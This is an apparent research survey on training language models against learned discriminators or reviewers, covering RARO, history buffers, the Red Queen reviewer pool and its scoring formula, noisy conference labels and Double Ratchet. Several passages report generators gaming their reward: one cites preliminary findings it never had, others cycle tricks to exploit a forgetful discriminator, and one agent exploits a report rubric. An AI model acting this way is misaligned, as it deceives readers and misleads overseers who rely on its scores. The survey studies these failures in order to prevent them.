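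A single language model plays both roles, with different instructions for each, and learns from both kinds of task in the same batch. This saves memory, and Cai and colleagues expected that skills learned in one role would help in the other. Each RARO training step took 15% longer on one task, and 32% longer on another, than a step of training with a program that checks the answers. RARO also needed more steps. The discriminator loses reward each time it prefers the generated answer to the expert's, which should counter any self-preference that comes from using one model for both roles.

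Cai and colleagues removed these features one at a time from a small model trained on DeepMath, a varied set of mathematics problems. The full method got 41.3% of the test problems right. Accuracy fell to 39.4% with separate models for the two roles, 38.6% without ties, and 36.9% when the discriminator was given only one answer at a time. Each figure has a standard deviation of nearly two points, so the first two drops could be chance. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell to 35.9% because the discriminator declared a tie every time, which gave it a steady reward of 0.55 and left the generator with nothing to learn from. Allowing ties protects a good generator from noise, but it can also stop training. Removing the store of past answers did at least as much damage as removing written reasoning.

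The main experiments compared RARO with several other methods that learn from the same expert answers. Where possible, they also compared it with GRPO using a true verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right.

| Task (model size) | Before training | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | With a true verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
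| DeepMath (7 billion) | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, win rate against expert poems (7 billion) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so a discriminator can learn to do much of what a verifier does, and RARO scored within 3.3 points of training with the true verifier. The best alternative was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the expert answers. DeepMath problems are often as hard to check as to solve, and RARO scored 8.7 points below training with the verifier. It still beat the best alternative, which rewarded reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable.

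A further test on DeepMath shows that the discriminator had learned something about correctness as well as origin. Cai and colleagues had the largest generator write 16 answers to each problem and used the discriminator to choose one through a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. Since every answer came from the generator, the discriminator could not have succeeded by recognising machine-made text.

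Poetry is closest to paper writing because no program can check the result. The expert examples were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, with prompts that GPT-5 wrote to fit them. GPT-5 also judged the results and chose the generated poem in 25.0% of pairs. This is better evidence than the discriminator's own score would be, but GPT-5's judgments may differ from those of human readers. Training was less steady than in mathematics. The rewards of both roles fluctuated, as did the scores on validation poems, though these trended upwards overall.

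### Learning from a discriminator that is barely better than chance

RARO uses ties to handle answers that become indistinguishable. A more recent method suggests that a discriminator can remain useful without ties when the answers are nearly indistinguishable. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate discriminator that sees one answer at a time and gives the probability that it comes from the reference set. That probability is the generator's whole reward, apart from a check on the output's format.

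On multiplication of four-digit numbers, the discriminator's accuracy fell to nearly 50% as the generator improved, yet it still gave lower scores to answers further from the truth. To see how both can happen, suppose 95% of the generator's answers are correct, and the discriminator spots every error but guesses whenever an answer is right. It will classify only about 51% of all answers correctly, but its scores can still be used to discourage the generator's errors. A discriminator's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the generator can still learn from it.

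With this reward the generator reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for training with a true verifier. On a task that asks for a molecule's chemical formula, it reached 81.6%, compared with 67.9% with the verifier. Bou and colleagues suggest that the graded score helps here because it can still give different scores to the answers in a group when all of them are wrong. Supervised fine-tuning reached 94.5% on the chemistry task but only 0.5% on multiplication.

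Larger discriminators did better in these experiments, unlike in Ye and colleagues' work. On multiplication, increasing the discriminator from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters raised the generator's accuracy from 86.1% to 94.9%. The difference from Ye and colleagues' results may be because Bou and colleagues skip the discriminator's updates whenever its recent accuracy is too high, which stops a capable discriminator from becoming too strong for the generator. The tasks also differ, and a larger model may be much better at spotting a wrong product but little better at recognising GPT-5-Chat's style.

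Bou and colleagues also compared a live discriminator with a frozen reviewer on scientific abstracts. The generator's instructions asked for a credible abstract but didn't name a field, while all the reference abstracts were biomedical. The frozen reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that the real abstracts were biomedical and had to pick the real one out of each pair. The generator's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters, much like the collapse that Goodfellow and colleagues had warned of. With a live discriminator, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and they stayed as varied as at the start. The two reviewers also ran on different models and gave different kinds of reward, so freezing the reviewer may not be the only reason the results differed. Still, the outcome agrees with Ye and colleagues' more direct comparison.

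### The assumption that the human example is better

All these methods treat the human or expert example as the better one without checking whether it is. RARO's discriminator earns a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's poem, even if the generated poem is better. If the discriminator can recognise the expert's poem by something other than its quality, the generator loses reward for a better poem, and the discriminator may learn to judge style instead of quality. The SPIN paper acknowledges a related problem, that a fixed set of answers limits how well a model trained to imitate them can perform.

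The assumption that the examples are good is safest where someone has checked them. Cai and colleagues took their Countdown answers from GPT-5 and discarded the puzzles it failed to solve, so every expert answer was correct. The assumption is much weaker for papers, because conferences reject many human submissions, and a discriminator that treats all human papers as good examples would learn to accept these too. Limiting the examples to accepted papers would raise the standard, but the discriminator would still not be trained to reject weak human papers.

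Text can also resemble good human work without having what makes that work valuable. In their final experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a generator to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, using funded proposals as the reference set. People with or studying for a biomedical PhD saw a real and a generated abstract side by side and picked the wrong one as real 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Abstracts by leading commercial models misled them in 21–37% of cases. But the generator received only each proposal's title, so it had no preliminary findings to report. As training went on, it began to cite such findings anyway to support its hypotheses, because real applicants do so and imitating them earned reward.

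A verifier, where one exists, can limit the reward for imitation. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) count the discriminator's score only for answers that pass the verifier, and they train the discriminator only on such answers. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward however human it looks, and the discriminator learns how people's answers differ from correct generated ones. Papers have no such verifier, but *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need one. Its discriminator receives only features that the developer has chosen. A developer could leave out length or stock phrases so that the generator gains nothing by copying them, but would have to know in advance which features reflect quality.

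## Which earlier outputs the reviewer learns to reject

### How a reviewer forgets

A reviewer that retrains only on the generator's latest outputs can stop recognising faults that it used to catch. Suppose every paper either overclaims, pads its argument with needless equations or has neither fault. Among human papers, 10% overclaim, 10% have needless equations and 80% have neither fault. In round 1, the generator overclaims in 50% of its papers and adds needless equations in 2%. In round 2, it overclaims in 2% and adds needless equations in 50%. A discriminator that sees equal numbers of human and generated papers, and follows the best rule from Goodfellow and colleagues' theory, gives these probabilities that a paper is human:

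| Paper | Trained on round 1 | Trained on round 2 | Trained on both rounds equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaims | 17% | 83% | 28% |
| Has needless equations | 83% | 17% | 28% |
| Has neither fault | 63% | 63% | 63% |

After round 1, the generator does best by switching to needless equations, which earn a higher score than a faultless paper. After round 2, it does best by going back to overclaiming. Better training would not prevent this, because once overclaiming has almost vanished from the current outputs, it is a sign of human authorship, and a perfect discriminator would reward it. The pair could repeat this cycle indefinitely. The discriminator's accuracy on the latest outputs would not reveal the cycle, because it is the same in every round.

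In the last column, the discriminator trains on generated papers from both rounds. It now scores a paper with either fault below a faultless one, so the generator gets higher scores by dropping both faults.

Neural networks can also forget an older skill when training on new examples changes the weights it depended on. Cai and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed RARO's replay buffer, which mixes past answers into the discriminator's training. After about 300 steps, the discriminator's reward began to swing sharply. They concluded that the generator was cycling through a set of tricks to exploit the discriminator's forgetting. Eventually the discriminator declared a tie every time, as it also did when it judged without written reasoning.

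On the DeepMath problems, a small model reached 41.3% accuracy with the buffer and 35.4% without it, the largest loss from removing any of the five features tested. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers reached 35.7%, so without the buffer the adversarial game had no advantage over imitation. The 5.9-point drop is large compared with the figures' standard deviations, so the particular test problems drawn are unlikely to explain it. But the standard deviations don't cover differences between training runs, which could be large when training is this unstable.

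### The hall of fame and the history buffer

Researchers in evolutionary computing met this problem long before language models. In competitive evolution, two populations of programs, such as game players, improve by trying to beat each other. Because each population needs to beat only its current opponents, the same strategies can disappear and return repeatedly. *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (Rosin and Belew, 1997) proposed a "hall of fame" that keeps the best individual from every generation. New players face a sample of these old champions as well as their current opponents, so a strategy that works only against the latest opponents scores lower.

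Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, applied a similar idea to images. They wanted a program to estimate where a person is looking from a picture of one eye. Simulated pictures are labelled with the exact gaze direction but look artificial, so one network (the "refiner") made them more realistic while a discriminator learned to tell them from photographs. The team warned that if the discriminator is trained only on the newest pictures, the refiner may reintroduce old flaws that the discriminator no longer detects. They reasoned that the discriminator should be able to reject every picture the refiner has ever produced, because all of them are fake.

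They therefore drew half of the refined pictures in each batch from the current refiner and half from a history buffer of fixed size. After each step, new pictures replaced a random part of the buffer, so old pictures left gradually rather than at a fixed age. For example, if the buffer holds ten batches and each step replaces half a batch, a picture stays for 20 steps on average, though a few stay much longer.

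A gaze program trained on pictures refined with the history buffer was off by 7.8 degrees on real photographs. Without the buffer, the error was 12.2 degrees, and the refined pictures had visible flaws around the corners of the eyes. Training on unrefined simulated pictures gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so refining them without the buffer was slightly worse than not refining them. The error on real photographs is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the discriminator's judgment.

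A hall of fame keeps the old generators, whereas a history buffer keeps only what they produced. An old generator could write new papers on request, but a stored paper is a fixed example that a discriminator might learn to recognise individually. Storing papers takes much less compute, because nobody has to keep running the old generators.

### How far back to look

Methods for language models differ in which earlier outputs they use. Three approaches are more recent than SPIN and RARO. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) adds a store of recent answers to the adversarial distillation method of Ye and colleagues. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trains a generator to write the reasoning behind an answer it is given, and a critic to distinguish this reasoning from real reasoning. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system by Iacob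 and colleagues, uses an adversarial pool.

| Method | Earlier outputs used | How long they stay in use |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Answers from the previous version | One round |
| RARO, by Cai and colleagues | All past answers, for half of the discriminator's comparisons | The whole run |
| Persistent negatives, by Ma and colleagues | Recent answers, for half of each discriminator batch | 16 steps |
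| TraceForge, by Wang | Reasoning that fooled the critic | Not specified |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, by Iacob and colleagues | Outputs that the displaced reviewer accepted | Until the next replacement |

SPIN trains each new version to reject outputs from only the previous version. The new version starts as a copy of the previous one, so it retains what it learned earlier only to the extent that the latest training doesn't overwrite it. T-SPIN adds a comparison with the earliest answers, which may reduce forgetting, but its benefit could also come from keeping the training signal from vanishing.

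At the other extreme, RARO stores every past answer with its question and the expert's answer, and the discriminator judges the stored pairs again instead of reusing its old verdicts. Every trick stays in the store, however long the generator takes to return to it. But the store also fills up with poor answers from early in training. If the method samples the whole store evenly, a third of the stored answers it uses at step 300 come from the first 100 steps. Many of these may be so much worse than the expert's that the discriminator learns little from them.

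Even with the full history, RARO's rewards kept oscillating when the task was writing poems. Cai and colleagues do not know how much of this is harmful instability and how much is alternation between equally good styles, which may do no harm.

### Mixing recent answers with new ones

Ma and colleagues, most of them at Meta, chose a store between these extremes. It keeps the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a generated answer and an answer from GPT-5-Chat. The generated answers are the "negatives", the examples that the discriminator should score low. GPT-5-Chat is the teacher, the stronger model that the generator learns from, as in Ye and colleagues' method, which the rest of the training also follows.

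Once the store has enough comparisons, half of each discriminator batch comes from it. These replace new comparisons, so the discriminator trains on no more examples than before. GRPO uses only new answers, so old answers affect the generator only through the discriminator's scores.

To explain why the choice of negatives matters, Ma and colleagues prove that the best possible score for an answer is:

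score = log(teacher's probability of the answer ÷ its probability among the negatives) + a constant for the prompt

For the proof, take two possible answers, i and j. When both appear in a comparison, either the teacher wrote i and the generator wrote j, or the reverse. The odds in favour of the teacher having written i are:

odds = (teacher's probability of i × negatives' probability of j) ÷ (teacher's probability of j × negatives' probability of i)

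The discriminator's loss on this pair is lowest when i's score exceeds j's by the logarithm of these odds, which equals the log ratio for i minus the log ratio for j. Scoring each answer by its log ratio therefore minimizes the loss on every pair at once. The constant doesn't matter because adding it to every score leaves the gaps unchanged. The proof assumes a finite set of possible answers and a discriminator that can assign any score to any of them.

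Since the negatives appear in the formula, changing them changes the reward itself. With a share ρ of old answers, the probability of an answer among the negatives becomes:

(1 − ρ) × current generator's probability + ρ × probability in the store

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time, while the current generator gives it only 20% of the time. When trained on new answers alone, the best discriminator scores A above B by log 16, or about 2.77. Now suppose half of the negatives come from the store, and half of the stored answers are A. A then makes up 35% of the negatives, and the gap falls to about 2.01. The discriminator still scores A higher, but the reward reacts less strongly to the generator's current behavior.

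In this example, the smaller gap would not affect the generator. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so with only two scores, the advantages depend on how many answers of each kind are in the group. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the store affects the generator only if it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing. It can do so when there are more than two kinds of answer. In the example of the two faults, papers with needless equations ranked above faultless papers before older papers were added, and below them afterwards.

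The store also limits how much the discriminator can forget. When old comparisons supply half of the training, the average loss is at least half of the loss on those comparisons, so the discriminator can't reach a low loss overall while doing badly on recent faults. This protection lasts only while the faults remain in the store, which covers 16 training steps, about 2% of the 748 steps in the adversarial phase that the team analysed in detail. If the generator returned to a trick after 100 steps, the discriminator might have forgotten it.

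#### The bias from old answers

Old answers can mislead the discriminator about how the generator behaves now. Suppose the generator with the two faults has improved until its papers match human papers exactly, but half of the discriminator's negatives still come from rounds 1 and 2, split equally between them. The best discriminator would then give an overclaiming paper a 36% chance of being human and a faultless paper 56%. The generator would keep reducing its overclaiming even though it already overclaims no more often than people do. This would be welcome for a real fault, but the same pressure against a harmless turn of phrase would push the generator away from normal human writing.

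Ma and colleagues compare the reward the discriminator has learned with the ideal reward based on the current generator alone:

expected squared error = variance + bias²

If training on new answers alone has no bias, as the team assumes, then adding old answers reduces the error only if it lowers the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. In the example with answers A and B, adding old answers lowers the ideal gap by about 0.77, so the variance of the estimated gap would have to fall by more than about 0.59, the square of that change. The team did not measure the variance or the bias, so it is unknown whether real training meets this condition.

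This argument is also in some tension with the concern about forgetting. The calculation treats the ideal reward based on the current generator as the right target. Yet in the example of the two faults, that reward makes the generator cycle, even when the discriminator estimates it perfectly. The shift that the calculation counts as bias breaks the cycle. A store could therefore help even if it increased the error as Ma and colleagues define it.

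#### What the store changed in practice

Ma and colleagues trained two generators with and without the store, in three pairs of runs for each. Three other language models then scored the generated answers against reference answers on four sets of prompts. A result of 50 means the two kinds of answer scored equally well.

| Generator | Judge | Before training | New answers only | With stored answers |
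|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The store added between 1.0 and 2.0 percentage points on average, with the same amount of discriminator training. These gains are small, but so are the original method's. The store's gains ranged from about a quarter to nearly twice the original method's gain, depending on the generator and the judge.

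The version with the store also did better in all 24 combinations of generator, judge and prompt set. Ma and colleagues point out that these are far from 24 independent tests, because the judges scored the same answers. All the judges were language models, so the results don't show that people would also prefer that version's answers.

The evidence that the store reduces forgetting is weaker. In one pair of runs, the team tested the discriminator on the generator's newest answers just before each update. Without the store, its accuracy fell below 50% six times in 748 updates, meaning it chose the generated answer more often than the teacher's. With the store, this happened once. Accuracy also varied less from step to step, with a standard deviation of 0.068 instead of 0.087, while the average hardly changed (90.3% and 89.4%).

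A generator returning to a forgotten trick would produce such dips, but a new trick would produce them too. The dips are also rare. Even if they were independent and equally likely in both runs, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about one time in eight. The two generators also developed differently, so some of the improvement may have come from the generator rather than the discriminator.

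In a further test, both final discriminators ranked the same answers to 128 prompts. Their rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.80. The store had therefore changed how the discriminator ranked answers, and GRPO could pass that change on to the generator, although the test covered only one pair of discriminators.

Ma and colleagues report results for only one mixture, half old and half new, and one store size. They mention exploratory runs that favoured more recent comparisons, or ones the discriminator had found difficult, but give no results for them. The preference for recent comparisons was so slight that, in a 16-step store, the newest would be less than 2% more likely to be drawn than the oldest. The best share and age of old answers therefore remain unknown. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* used only 10% older data, and RARO's results come from a full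 history, but the tasks and models differ too much for a comparison between methods to show which share or age is best.

### Keeping only what got past a reviewer

A developer can keep the old outputs that a reviewer misjudged, instead of choosing them by age. In TraceForge, the generator writes 5,000 pieces of reasoning in each of five rounds, and the critic compares them with real reasoning by the same family of models. Reasoning that fools the critic becomes training data for the critic. The rest goes into preference pairs, which train the generator to favour one text over another.

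This focuses the critic's training on its current mistakes, but it could also cause forgetting. The critic no longer trains on the faults it already catches, so later training may weaken its ability to catch them. The preference pairs may compensate by teaching the generator to avoid those faults. How well the rule works also depends on the critic. When Wang tried a critic smaller than the generator, it scored well on held-out examples but soon relied on superficial clues and gave the generator nothing useful to learn from. Such a critic would select outputs that lacked those clues, whether or not their reasoning was good.

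GPT-6.1-Sol gave the generated reasoning an average probability of 0.54 of being genuine before the five rounds and 0.68 after them. It gave real reasoning 0.66. Wang did not run the same training without the selection rule, so the improvement might have come from adversarial training in general. Wang also doesn't specify whether the critic keeps reasoning from earlier rounds.

Iacob and colleagues select earlier outputs in a similar way but use them for a different purpose. When a new reviewer replaces an old one, the papers or code changes that the old one had accepted become the adversarial pool. Candidate reviewers can earn credit for rejecting outputs in this pool, which is empty until the first replacement.

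Testing candidate reviewers only on papers the displaced reviewer accepted makes it easier to tell the candidates apart. Suppose the displaced reviewer accepted 200 of 1,000 generated papers, and two candidates both reject 780 of the other 800. If one candidate also rejects 20 of the 200 accepted papers and the other rejects 150, their rejection rates on all 1,000 papers are 80% and 93%. On the 200 accepted papers alone, the rates are 10% and 75%, so a much smaller sample would be enough to choose between them. However, a candidate also raises its score by rejecting any good papers among the 200.

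The pool helps to choose between existing reviewers and does not directly train new ones. Both of the main reviewing standards had appeared early in the search on papers, and the pool tipped the choice towards the stricter one. Under that standard, a paper had to meet several conditions at once, and the reviewer was not to be "swayed by fluent writing alone". Under the other, the reviewer was to accept a coherent paper with adequate evidence "despite presentation flaws".

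#### What a rebuilt pool can forget

Each reviewer in this system is a program that stays fixed after the search creates it, so its skills don't fade during later training. The system can still lose a reviewer's rules when the search replaces it with one from a different branch of the archive that lacks them. In a search on the Polyglot coding benchmark, for example, the third reviewer promoted descended from an earlier ancestor than the second and did not inherit the second's rules.

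The pool protects against this only in the short term, because each replacement overwrites it. Suppose reviewer B, which rejects papers that overclaim, replaces reviewer A, which accepts them. The pool now contains overclaiming papers, so any candidate that accepts them loses credit. The writers adapt to B, which turns out to accept needless equations. When reviewer C takes over, the papers that B accepted replace those in the pool. These have needless equations but don't overclaim, because B rejected the ones that did.

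A candidate that rejects needless equations but accepts overclaiming now gets full credit on the pool. Reviewer A may be such a candidate. It would have scored close to zero on the first pool, which consisted of papers it had accepted, but those mistakes don't lower its score on the new pool. The ground-truth anchor could still exclude A if enough of the anchor's rejected human papers overclaim in the same way.

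Displaced reviewers did return in the search on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. There were 11 replacements but only eight different reviewers, so some must have held the position more than once. This is not clear evidence of forgetting, because five of the reviewers had nearly equal scores on the trusted labels, between 0.19 and 0.22, and further testing alone might have changed their order.

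The mathematical analysis by Iacob and colleagues allows for such setbacks. Within an epoch, the pool is fixed and all candidates are scored on it. When a replacement changes the pool, the guarantee weakens by the most that the change could alter any reviewer's score. A new reviewer can therefore score best on the current pool but worse than its predecessor on an older one.

A cumulative pool would keep the outputs that each replaced reviewer had accepted, much as a hall of fame keeps every champion. It need not add much computation, because each test of a reviewer uses one paper drawn from the pool. But faults that the generator stopped producing long ago would take up a growing share of the tests, unless the developer reserved a fixed share for the newest outputs, as Shrivastava and colleagues did. Iacob and colleagues compared searches with and without a pool, but did not test a cumulative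 pool against one rebuilt each time the reviewer is replaced.

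## Combining accuracy on trusted labels with a reward for rejection

One candidate reviewer may do best on the trusted labels and another on the pool, so the search needs a rule for weighing the two results. Iacob and colleagues combine them into one score:

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

Here p₊ is the share of the anchor's good papers that the reviewer accepts, p₋ is the share of the anchor's bad papers that it rejects, and r is the share of the adversarial pool that it rejects. "Good" and "bad" mean only that the conference accepted or rejected the paper. At checkpoints during the search, the highest-scoring candidate becomes the reviewer, and the current reviewer stays if there is a tie. The system calculates the score from cautious estimates of the three shares instead of raw rates, which lowers the score of a candidate that has judged few papers.

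### What the weights reward

Half of the score comes from accepting good human papers, and the other half comes equally from rejecting bad ones and rejecting the pool. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0.5, all from the good papers. One that rejects everything also scores 0.5, with 0.25 from the bad papers and 0.25 from the pool. Accepting a random 30% of all papers gives the same total (0.15 + 0.175 + 0.175). A reviewer therefore gains nothing from becoming stricter or more lenient towards all papers. To score above 0.5, it has to accept good human papers more often than bad ones or more often than the pool.

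On an anchor with equal numbers of good and bad papers, accuracy is the average of p₊ and p₋, so the score can also take this form:

Q = accuracy on the anchor + (r − p₋)/4

The pool raises a reviewer's score above its anchor accuracy only if the reviewer rejects pooled papers more often than it rejects bad human papers. If it rejects both at the same rate, the pool doesn't change its score.

### A worked example

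Two reviewers from the search on papers show how the terms trade off. Iacob and colleagues tested both on 100 held-out papers, 50 good and 50 bad. The earlier reviewer judged 84% of them correctly and accepted 42%. The "adversarial" reviewer, which the search selected once the pool was in use, judged 80% correctly and accepted 32%.

Iacob and colleagues do not split these totals into good and bad papers, but we can calculate the split if each reviewer gave a verdict on every paper. If the earlier reviewer accepted g good papers and b bad ones, then g + b = 42 and its correct verdicts total g + (50 − b) = 84, so g is 38 and b is 4. The same calculation gives 31 good papers and 1 bad one for the adversarial reviewer.

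| | Earlier reviewer | Adversarial reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers accepted, out of 50 | 38 | 31 |
| Bad papers rejected, out of 50 | 46 | 49 |
| p₊ | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| p₋ | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Q | 0.610 + r/4 | 0.555 + r/4 |

The adversarial reviewer's score starts 0.055 below the earlier reviewer's, and each additional percentage point of the pool it rejects adds 0.0025. It therefore scores higher only if it rejects over 22 percentage points more of the pool than the earlier reviewer does. This margin is only a guide to the real search, which used cautious estimates and a different set of anchor papers.

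The adversarial reviewer's stricter standard leads it to accept seven fewer good papers and reject only three more bad ones. Iacob and colleagues write that choosing such a reviewer "costs raw accuracy by construction", but the formula does not require accuracy to fall. A reviewer that learned to spot the pool's particular faults and judged human papers as before would raise r without losing accuracy on the anchor. With only 100 papers, the four-point difference in accuracy could also be chance.

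### How far the pool can outweigh the anchor

Going from rejecting none of the pool to rejecting all of it adds 0.25 to the score. A 50-point fall in p₊ subtracts the same amount. Some extreme cases show what the formula therefore treats as equal:

| Reviewer | p₊ | p₋ | r | Accuracy on anchor | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every human paper correctly, accepts the whole pool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.75 |
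| Rejects half of the good papers, all of the bad ones and the whole pool | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Accepts every human paper, rejects the whole pool | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.75 |

The last of these detects machine-written text and does not assess quality. It would still score higher than the earlier reviewer from the worked example unless that reviewer rejected at least 56% of the pool. The anchor restrains the search, because every loss on human papers lowers the score, but it sets no minimum accuracy. Nothing so extreme happened in the search on papers, where the adversarial reviewer kept 80% accuracy. The harm from trading accuracy for rejections would also depend on whether the pooled papers deserve rejection, which the formula assumes.

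If the pool had a smaller weight, the adversarial reviewer would need a larger lead on it to justify the trade. For example, if the pool's weight fell from 1/4 to 1/8 and the difference went to bad human papers, the required lead would rise from 22 points to over 38. Iacob and colleagues did not vary this weight, so there is no evidence that 1/4 is the best choice.

#### A minimum accuracy instead of a trade

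A developer could instead set a fixed minimum accuracy on the anchor, which Iacob and colleagues do not do, and have the search choose the qualifying candidate that rejects the most of the pool. With a minimum of 82%, the adversarial reviewer in the example would be excluded however much of the pool it rejected. With a minimum of 75%, both reviewers would qualify, and the adversarial one would win even if it rejected only one percentage point more of the pool. Accuracy above the minimum would not affect the choice, so a developer might prefer to use the minimum only to exclude candidates and then choose among the rest by Q.

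A floor on overall accuracy would not specifically protect good papers. On DeepSWE, where a program's tests show which code changes work, Iacob and colleagues compared the search's final code reviewer with earlier ones on 337 changes that both had judged. The final reviewer accepted only 19% of the failing changes, compared with 85% for its predecessors, but it also accepted only 47% of the working ones, compared with 89%. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.64 even though acceptance of working changes nearly halved. A developer who wants to rule out such a reviewer could set a separate floor for p₊.

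With only 50 good papers in the anchor, a reviewer that would accept 70% of good papers in the long run would fall below a 65% floor by chance about one time in five. If the floor is set relative to the current reviewer, so that each new reviewer may be two points less accurate than the last, ten replacements could lower accuracy by 20 points. An absolute floor avoids this, but if no candidate reaches it, the search keeps its current reviewer.

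### How reliable the anchor is

All of this treats the conference's decisions as correct, but another committee might have decided differently. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to *APRES*, the source of the anchor's papers, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers both times. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) report in *Review Arcade* that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, but accepted only about 15% of those that the other rejected.

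An "accept" label is therefore much less reliable than a "reject" label, yet the formula gives half of its weight to p₊, the share calculated from the accepted papers. A different committee might have rejected about half of these papers, possibly including some of the seven good papers that the adversarial reviewer gave up.

Individual reviewers' scores follow a similar pattern. Hatzel and colleagues studied 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing platform for computational linguistics. Different reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.41 for rejected papers, 0.21 for accepted papers and 0.31 for the two combined, though only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review. They cite correlations from other studies ranging from 0.14 for a sample of ICLR papers to 0.55 for NeurIPS, after a correction in the NeurIPS study for reviewers who use the scale differently.

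#### What noisy labels do to the score

Noise in committee decisions also limits how well any reviewer can do on the anchor. As a rough calculation, suppose a quarter of submissions deserve acceptance, and two committees each accept a quarter and make their mistakes independently. If each committee would reject half of the papers the other accepts, a perfect reviewer would match only about 79% of one committee's decisions on an anchor split evenly between accepted and rejected papers.

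The earlier reviewer matched 84%, and a reviewer from a comparison search with fixed scoring matched 88%. Part of the excess may be luck, and the anchor's papers may be easier to tell apart than ordinary submissions. NeurIPS publishes rejected papers only if their authors agree, so the public ones may not be typical. The reviewers may also have picked up signs of acceptance that have little to do with quality, or the underlying language model's training data may have included some of the papers and decisions. Beyond a certain point, higher accuracy on the anchor may not mean better judgment.

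Random errors in the anchor's labels also give the pool more influence than its weight suggests. If a fifth of those labels are wrong, a reviewer that is truly 10 points more accurate than another will score only 6 points higher on the anchor. Differences on the pool do not shrink this way, because every pooled paper counts as one to reject. With more label errors, a higher score on the pool can therefore more easily outweigh a real loss of accuracy.

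#### What a good anchor rules out

Better labels would reduce this problem, but reviewers would still be limited by them. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets reviewers drift over successive replacements, and that even a good one "confines them to its own decision boundary". A reviewer would lose credit for rejecting a paper the conference had accepted, even if it noticed leaked test data, and for accepting a valuable but unusual paper the conference had turned down. The search can learn to predict the conference's decisions, but the anchor doesn't reward improving on them.

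Iacob and colleagues conclude that any improvement beyond the anchor must come from adding further objectives to it. The pool is one such objective, but it rewards a reviewer only for finding new reasons to reject papers, and nothing else in the formula rewards finding new reasons to accept them.

### Ten labels and a separate audit

A much smaller set of trusted labels may be enough if the developer also guards against overfitting to it. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Double Ratchet, a method for tasks that lack a reliable measure of success. Its reviewer is a metric made of small detectors, each checking an output for one kind of flaw. The method searches over combinations of detectors while the agent whose work they score creates, revises and discards its own skills.

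The method searches for a metric that agrees with a reference set of only ten labelled items. It also uses consensus over unlabelled outputs to limit overfitting to those ten, and checks the metric against further labels that the search does not use.

The audit guards against choosing a metric that scored well by chance, which is a greater risk with ten labels than with 100. A metric that answers at random has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine of ten yes-or-no labels right. If a search tries 100 such metrics, the chance that at least one scores that well is about two in three. Labels not used in the search would probably expose such a metric, unless the developer kept revising it until it passed the audit.

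Zhang and colleagues tested the method on writing code, on database queries and on reports that have no reference answer. On held-out tasks, the agent improved 88–110% as much with the evolved metric as it did with ground truth or the best available rubric. Ten labels were therefore enough to replace a much better source of feedback in these tests, though papers may need more because their quality has more aspects and their labels are noisier.

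Without the anchor-based safeguards, the metric collapsed into what Zhang and colleagues call a vacuous detector, one that never finds anything. Consensus alone would not prevent this, since such detectors agree with one another perfectly.

The safeguards did not stop all reward hacking. In the report-writing task, the agent's skills came to exploit the rubric. The anchor kept the metric from becoming meaningless, but the labels did not cover this weakness, and an independent judge outside the loop had to find it. Adding one detector fixed the problem, and another judge then preferred the new reports to those from before the search in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. The score Q has no outside judge to find such weaknesses. A pool built from a displaced reviewer's acceptances can expose that reviewer's mistakes only if some candidate already rejects the papers that the reviewer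 wrongly accepted.

### Searching without an anchor

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Red Queen search to a setting without trusted labels. Agents had to complete office tasks in AutomationBench, a set of 600 workflows, and the search could replace its reviewers using only what it could observe during the task. The adapted search completed 33.7% of the tasks. HGM, the search method that the Red Queen system builds on, completed 31.8% under the same restriction. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs, and both methods scored 41.2% on a banking benchmark.

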